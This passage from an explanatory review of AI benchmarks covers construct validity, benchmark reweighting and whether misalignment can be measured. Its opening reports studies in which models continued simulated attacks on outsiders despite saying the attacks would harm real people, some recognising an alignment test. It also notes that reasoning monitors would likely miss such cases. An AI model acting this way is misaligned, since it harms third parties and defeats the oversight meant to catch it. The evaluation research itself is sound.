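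With about four additions of evidence about harm, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but it continued the attack just as often as before. Even with all 16 additions, it continued in all 25 runs, which implies a true rate of at least about 86%. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

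A benchmark of the model's judgments about whether an action is acceptable would have shown a large improvement as the researchers added information, but the model's conduct stayed the same. This gap between judgments and conduct also appeared in models other than Mythos 5. Six of the seven models compared often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depends on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

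The experiment also began with the attack already under way, so it measures how often a model stops rather than starts. It counted both preparing and attempting an attack as "continuing."

The incident also raises a problem for counting misconduct after release. Developers often use another model to read a model's reasoning and flag bad conduct. In a similar incident at Anthropic, such a monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look acceptable. The measured rate of misconduct in real traffic could therefore be low partly because monitors miss cases like this.

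To find out how common the behaviour is, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 other simulated exercises and recorded how often each attempted to complete an attack on an outsider:

| Model | Attempted an attack |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
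| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but the possibility of an alignment test also came up much more often in their reasoning. It came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from recognising the test.

Other figures in the table are also hard to interpret. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. GPT-5.5 never attempted to complete an attack, but its stated reasons were mainly practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the exercise, so it might well have gone further if the attack had been easier.

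## Attempts to make benchmarks predict use

Nobody can run a trial for every new model and every use, so researchers have also tried to make benchmarks better at predicting what happens in use. Andrew Bean, who led the UK trial of medical advice, also led *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers design benchmarks. The review examined 445 benchmarks for construct validity and found that almost all had a weakness in at least one area.

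### A review of 445 benchmarks

The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. It kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". It then used GPT-4o mini to screen out off-topic papers, which left 522. Finally, 29 experts read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

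For each paper, an expert recorded what quality the benchmark was meant to measure, what task stood in for it, how the scoring worked and what the paper's authors concluded. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the quality is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is answering the problems, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the key. The team reviewed 46 papers twice to check consistency. Agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 out of 1, which on a yes-or-no question means giving the same answer about 76% of the time, so these percentages are approximate:

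| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Definition of the quality to be measured | 78.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Reuse of data from other benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Exact-match scoring, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 16.0% |
| Evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned qualities whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness. At least 27% of the benchmarks included questions that the designers had chosen partly because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a US mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score does not predict how it will do with larger numbers.

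The review ends with eight recommendations. Designers should define the quality they want to measure, and keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score. They should choose questions that represent the whole task, explain the limits of any reused data, and check whether models saw the questions in training. They should report uncertainty when comparing models, study the mistakes models make, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures something important.

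This is good advice, but a designer could follow all of it without checking whether models with higher scores are more useful. The last recommendation is to provide a link to real applications, and a reasoned argument would satisfy it. The review also leaves out benchmarks that appeared after 2024 and those that companies publish without peer review, and HealthBench falls into both groups.

### Starting from the claim

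Salaudeen and colleagues begin with what someone wants to conclude from a score and work out what evidence that conclusion needs. They first ask whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy in an exam, or about an abstract quality, such as reasoning. Then they ask whether the benchmark measures what the claim is about.

They apply this to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry:

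| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model can answer other questions of this kind | The questions cover the subjects well, and the result holds for other sets of questions |
| The model would do well in a PhD qualifying exam | The same, and GPQA scores predict exam results |
| The model is good at reasoning in general | The same, and GPQA scores agree with other tests of reasoning more than with tests of memory |

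Experts wrote the GPQA questions and do much better on them than non-experts, which supports the first claim. Salaudeen and colleagues found no evidence in the original GPQA paper for the second claim, that scores predict later performance. They also suggest requiring stronger evidence where the potential harm is greater. For example, a claim about medical triage would need independent replication, unlike one about puzzle games.

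Claims about abstract qualities are the hardest to support this way. They require an account of how qualities such as scientific and medical reasoning relate to one another and to measurable results, and the researchers acknowledge that no such account exists for AI. A school can avoid this problem by testing directly whether a model's lesson ratings predict learning. But the framework only identifies missing evidence, which someone still has to collect. The researchers also say that judging whether the evidence is sufficient is subjective, so a developer and a regulator could reach different verdicts on the same benchmark.

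### Checking each step from benchmark to use

Claims about use often combine several studies. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, shows that the combined claim can be unsupported even when each study is sound. Vendors of legal research tools, for example, advertised them as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved text from trusted databases. In tests by Magesh and colleagues, products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

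Reynolds proposes describing the start and end of each step with the same five fields and checking whether they match. Suppose a model scores high on a legal reasoning benchmark, and an Ontario law firm wants to use a product built on the model to draft research memos. The firm claims that fewer than 3% of the memos will contain a serious defect after a lawyer has reviewed them.

| Field | Benchmark result | Firm's claim |
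|---|---|---|
| Object | The model alone | The model with a legal database, search settings, instructions and a reviewing lawyer |
| Population | New questions written to the benchmark's rules | Real requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable |
| Conditions | Fixed materials supplied with each question | A live search of the firm's database and a written review procedure |
| Outcome | The answer matches the key | The final memo has a false citation, an unsupported statement or a missing key case |
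| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

None of the five fields match, so the firm needs evidence for each. For the object, it has to test the whole system, including the lawyer's review. For the population, it should sample its own past requests, taking at most one from each client file. For the conditions, it should use its own database and also test whether adding irrelevant cases to the search results misleads the model. For the outcome, two lawyers should list the cases each memo must cite before anyone sees the drafts. For the period, the firm should test on its most recent files and retest after any update to the model or database.

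Reynolds illustrates the result with invented data. One of 200 reviewed memos on termination clauses has a defect, so the firm can be 95% confident that the true defect rate is below 2.35%, and the claim holds. For a second type of request, about notice periods, 18 of 200 memos have defects, and the claim fails. Such evidence requires a lot of reviewing. Even if every memo were flawless, the firm would have to check 99 of each type to be 95% confident that the defect rate was below 3%.

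By this point the firm no longer needs the benchmark score, because it has measured its own system directly. It still does not know whether the score predicts defects, since it tested only one system. To find out, it would have to run the same requests through several systems with different benchmark scores.

Even when all five fields match, the prediction can still rank two systems wrongly. Suppose systems A and B each draft 100 memos. A, which has the higher benchmark score, makes 10 defective drafts, and B makes 30. Lawyers catch 36 of the 40 defects, or 90%. Applying that rate to both systems predicts one defective final memo for A and three for B. But if B's defects are all invented citations, which are easy to catch, and A's are all omissions of important cases, which are hard to notice, the lawyers might catch all 30 of B's defects and only six of A's. A would then have four defective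 final memos and B none.

With B for the benchmark score, D for the quality of the draft and Z for the quality of the final memo, the correct calculation is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

The sum covers every possible draft quality d. The mistake is to use P(Z | D), the overall result of review, in place of P(Z | D, B), which can differ between systems. The substitution is valid if the benchmark score adds no information about the final memo once the draft's quality is known. For lesson ratings, the equivalent assumption is that whatever makes a model's ratings differ from the experts' is unrelated to learning, or corr(U, V) = 0 in the earlier formula.

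Spotting this second problem takes knowledge of the work, whereas comparing the five fields takes only careful record-keeping. Developers can help by publishing results for individual questions. In one dataset that Reynolds cites, adding irrelevant text to questions typically changed a model's overall score by only 0.7 percentage points, but changed its scores on individual questions by an average of 6.8 points. Gains on some questions had offset losses on others, and a law firm would want to know which questions got worse.

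### Reweighting the questions

Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, keep a benchmark's questions but change how much each one counts. A model's new score is a weighted sum of its results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_M x_M

Each x is the model's result on one question, and each w is the weight of that question. To find the weights, the researchers take pairs of models for which they know which one is preferred, and calculate a penalty for each pair:

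penalty = log(1 + e^−(s_preferred − s_other))

The penalty is 0.13 if the preferred model scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. A computer adjusts the weights to minimize the total penalty, which gives more weight to questions that preferred models do better on.

The researchers had results for more than 4,000 open models on about 21,000 questions. To test whether the weights carry over to larger models, they learned the weights from models below a certain size and used them to rank the models above that size. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings for models with at least 70 billion parameters. The preferences come from ArmoRM, GPT2 and DPA.

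| Preference | Equal weights | Best single task | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty (DPA) | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

In the first row, equal weights put 54% of pairs in the right order, little better than guessing, while learned weights got 78% right. In the second row, learned weights got 62% right, the same as the best single task. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that reweighting works only if the benchmark is already somewhat related to the preference.

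It also takes a lot of data, typically about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. A group of 20 models could be enough, but the researchers found such groups by trying many and checking which gave the best ranking of the larger models. They tried to pick a good group in advance based on the models' families and generations, but could not.

The study's three sources of preferences were reward models, systems trained to predict which of two replies someone would prefer, and no users took part. People supplied the training data for helpfulness, and GPT-4 supplied it for honesty. The reward models scored replies to IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. The study therefore shows that reweighted questions can predict how one kind of AI system will rate another.

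Real preferences could also be misleading, since some users in the UK medical trial and the Turkish school trial had a higher opinion of the tools than their own results justified. A benchmark weighted to match such opinions would favour models that satisfy users, whether or not they improve results.

The method would work equally well with a ranking of models by patients' recovery or pupils' learning. But ranking even 20 models would require 20 groups of patients or pupils, each large enough to distinguish one model's effect from another's. The effort would be worthwhile only if the weights remained valid for later models, and developers who knew the weights could train their models to do well on the most heavily weighted questions.

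### Estimating capabilities from many models' scores

Psychologists often infer an ability from the pattern of scores on several tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis by a co-author of the 445-benchmark review, applies this approach to 4,395 models. It uses their scores on 19 groups of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm or keeping track of objects that people swap.

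The usual method, factor analysis, treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden capabilities plus an error specific to that test. When Kearns tried it, one capability accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. It also rose with the number of parameters in the model, so it may have been little more than a measure of size. Kearns therefore made size an explicit cause:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

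Kearns also converted the scores to a scale that allows for guessing and for the way scores level off near 100%. Using this method, Kearns found three main capabilities, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first mostly involves simple counting and parsing, the second some reasoning and common sense, and the third multi-step reasoning.

Kearns concludes that including model size showed the single general capability to be an illusion. But an analysis of the converted scores without size found almost the same three capabilities, so the change of scale probably produced this result. Including size improved two statistics that balance a method's fit against its complexity, but worsened four other measures of fit.

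If the estimated capabilities are real, they should predict results on tests that weren't used to estimate them. Kearns left out one group of puzzles at a time, used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how scores on that group related to the capabilities, and then predicted the scores of the remaining 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The improvement over the earlier method is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single group of puzzles. A more sensitive test, which compares the two methods on each group of puzzles, also finds no significant difference (p ≈ 0.18).

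Kearns did not compare the capabilities with any result outside the benchmark, so even a clear success would have shown only that scores on some puzzles predict scores on others. The capabilities might have nothing to do with teaching or patient care. Scores can also correlate for reasons other than a shared capability, as with the halo effect in the classroom study.

### Are general scores good enough to rank models?

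Some buyers only want to know which of two models is likely to be better at most things. General benchmarks may help them because models good at one task tend to be good at others. In Kearns's data, scores on every pair of puzzle groups were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.64. Ilić and Gignac found a similar pattern in 591 models and 12 tests. Rankings can also stay the same when standards change. The five models compared earlier kept the same order when Cognition made FrontierCode much stricter. METR's pilot provides some evidence from people's work. People worked faster with Claude Fable 5 than with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and most general benchmarks would probably have ranked the two models the same way.

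This is a good argument for using benchmarks to shortlist models, but a weaker one for using them to make the final choice. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.64 means two tests put about 73% of pairs of models in the same order. Many of those pairs are easy to order because the models range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation fell to 0.48, which corresponds to about 67% of pairs in the same order. Buyers usually compare models that are closer still.

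A single score may also have become less informative. Reynolds cites Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks. One underlying dimension explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% with the inclusion of newer models that reason at length before answering.

These figures mostly measure how well tests predict other tests. In Gutierrez and colleagues' study, equal-weight benchmark scores correlated at only 0.04 to 0.37 with simulated preferences. Results that depend on more than a correct answer can differ even more from test scores. In METR's study of maintainers, for example, GPT-5 had a high test score but poor code quality.

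A ranking also can't show whether using the best model is better than using none. In the UK medical trial, the control group named relevant conditions more often than the people using models.

### Can misalignment be measured at all?

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that for sufficiently complex goals, where we most need to measure misalignment, even its degree is impossible to measure in principle. Developers train models on proxies because nobody can write down in full what people want. LaCroix argues that an evaluator would need that same full description to measure how far a proxy falls short, and that anyone who had a reliable measure of the shortfall could use it to build a better proxy.

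Two further problems strengthen the argument. First, using a system can change the data evaluators rely on. If a policing system sends officers to areas with many past arrests, they will make more arrests there, and the system's predictions will appear correct. Second, people want different things, so a system may work well for its developer and badly for the people it affects. LaCroix accepts that measurement may be feasible for simple, well-specified tasks, and thinks narrow scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, are easier to align.

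However, researchers can compare a model's output with a noisy outcome without stating the whole goal. Hardy and Kim never wrote a formula for good teaching, but they could still compare models' ratings with how much pupils learned. Let X be the ratings, G the part of the outcome that reflects the goal, and N everything else that affects the outcome. The outcome is then Z = G + N, and

cov(X, Z) = cov(X, G) + cov(X, N)

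Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. If N is unrelated to the ratings, the last term is zero. The ratings then have the same covariance with the outcome as with the goal, even though nobody has observed G separately or can define it. Noise makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

The reply therefore depends on whether N is unrelated to the model's output. That was uncertain in the classroom study, because schools mostly did not match pupils with teachers at random. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so the two groups should be alike on average in everything else at the start. A tool can still affect the outcome without serving the goal. In Kenya, for example, withholding unnecessary medicines could have made treatment look less successful, because more patients might have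 sought further care. Researchers can investigate a problem like this without a complete definition of health, by checking prescriptions or following patients for longer.

LaCroix's claim that a measure of the shortfall would lead to a better proxy is also hasty. Pupils' results can show that a model's ratings of lessons are misleading on average without showing how it should rate the next one, so a shortfall can be measurable even if nobody yet knows how to reduce it.

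The argument that misalignment is "impossible in principle" to measure is stronger when it concerns a complex goal as a whole. Mathematics results don't capture pupils' happiness, and the two sometimes conflict. If a model gives higher ratings to teachers whose pupils learn less mathematics, a school has reason to distrust the ratings even if it values other things too. If the model gives higher ratings to teachers whose pupils learn more, the ratings may still work against pupils' happiness. Researchers could measure happiness as well, but no measurement will settle how much mathematics is worth giving up for it. The claim is therefore too strong for a part of the goal that people agree on, but it may well be right for a single figure that covers everything they want.

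LaCroix concludes that people deciding whether to use AI have to weigh the harm of being wrong, and ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up in exchange. The law firm in Reynolds's example makes such a judgment when it tolerates defects in up to 3% of its memos. Testing can show whether the system meets that limit, but the firm has to justify the limit, including to the clients who would be harmed by a defective memo.
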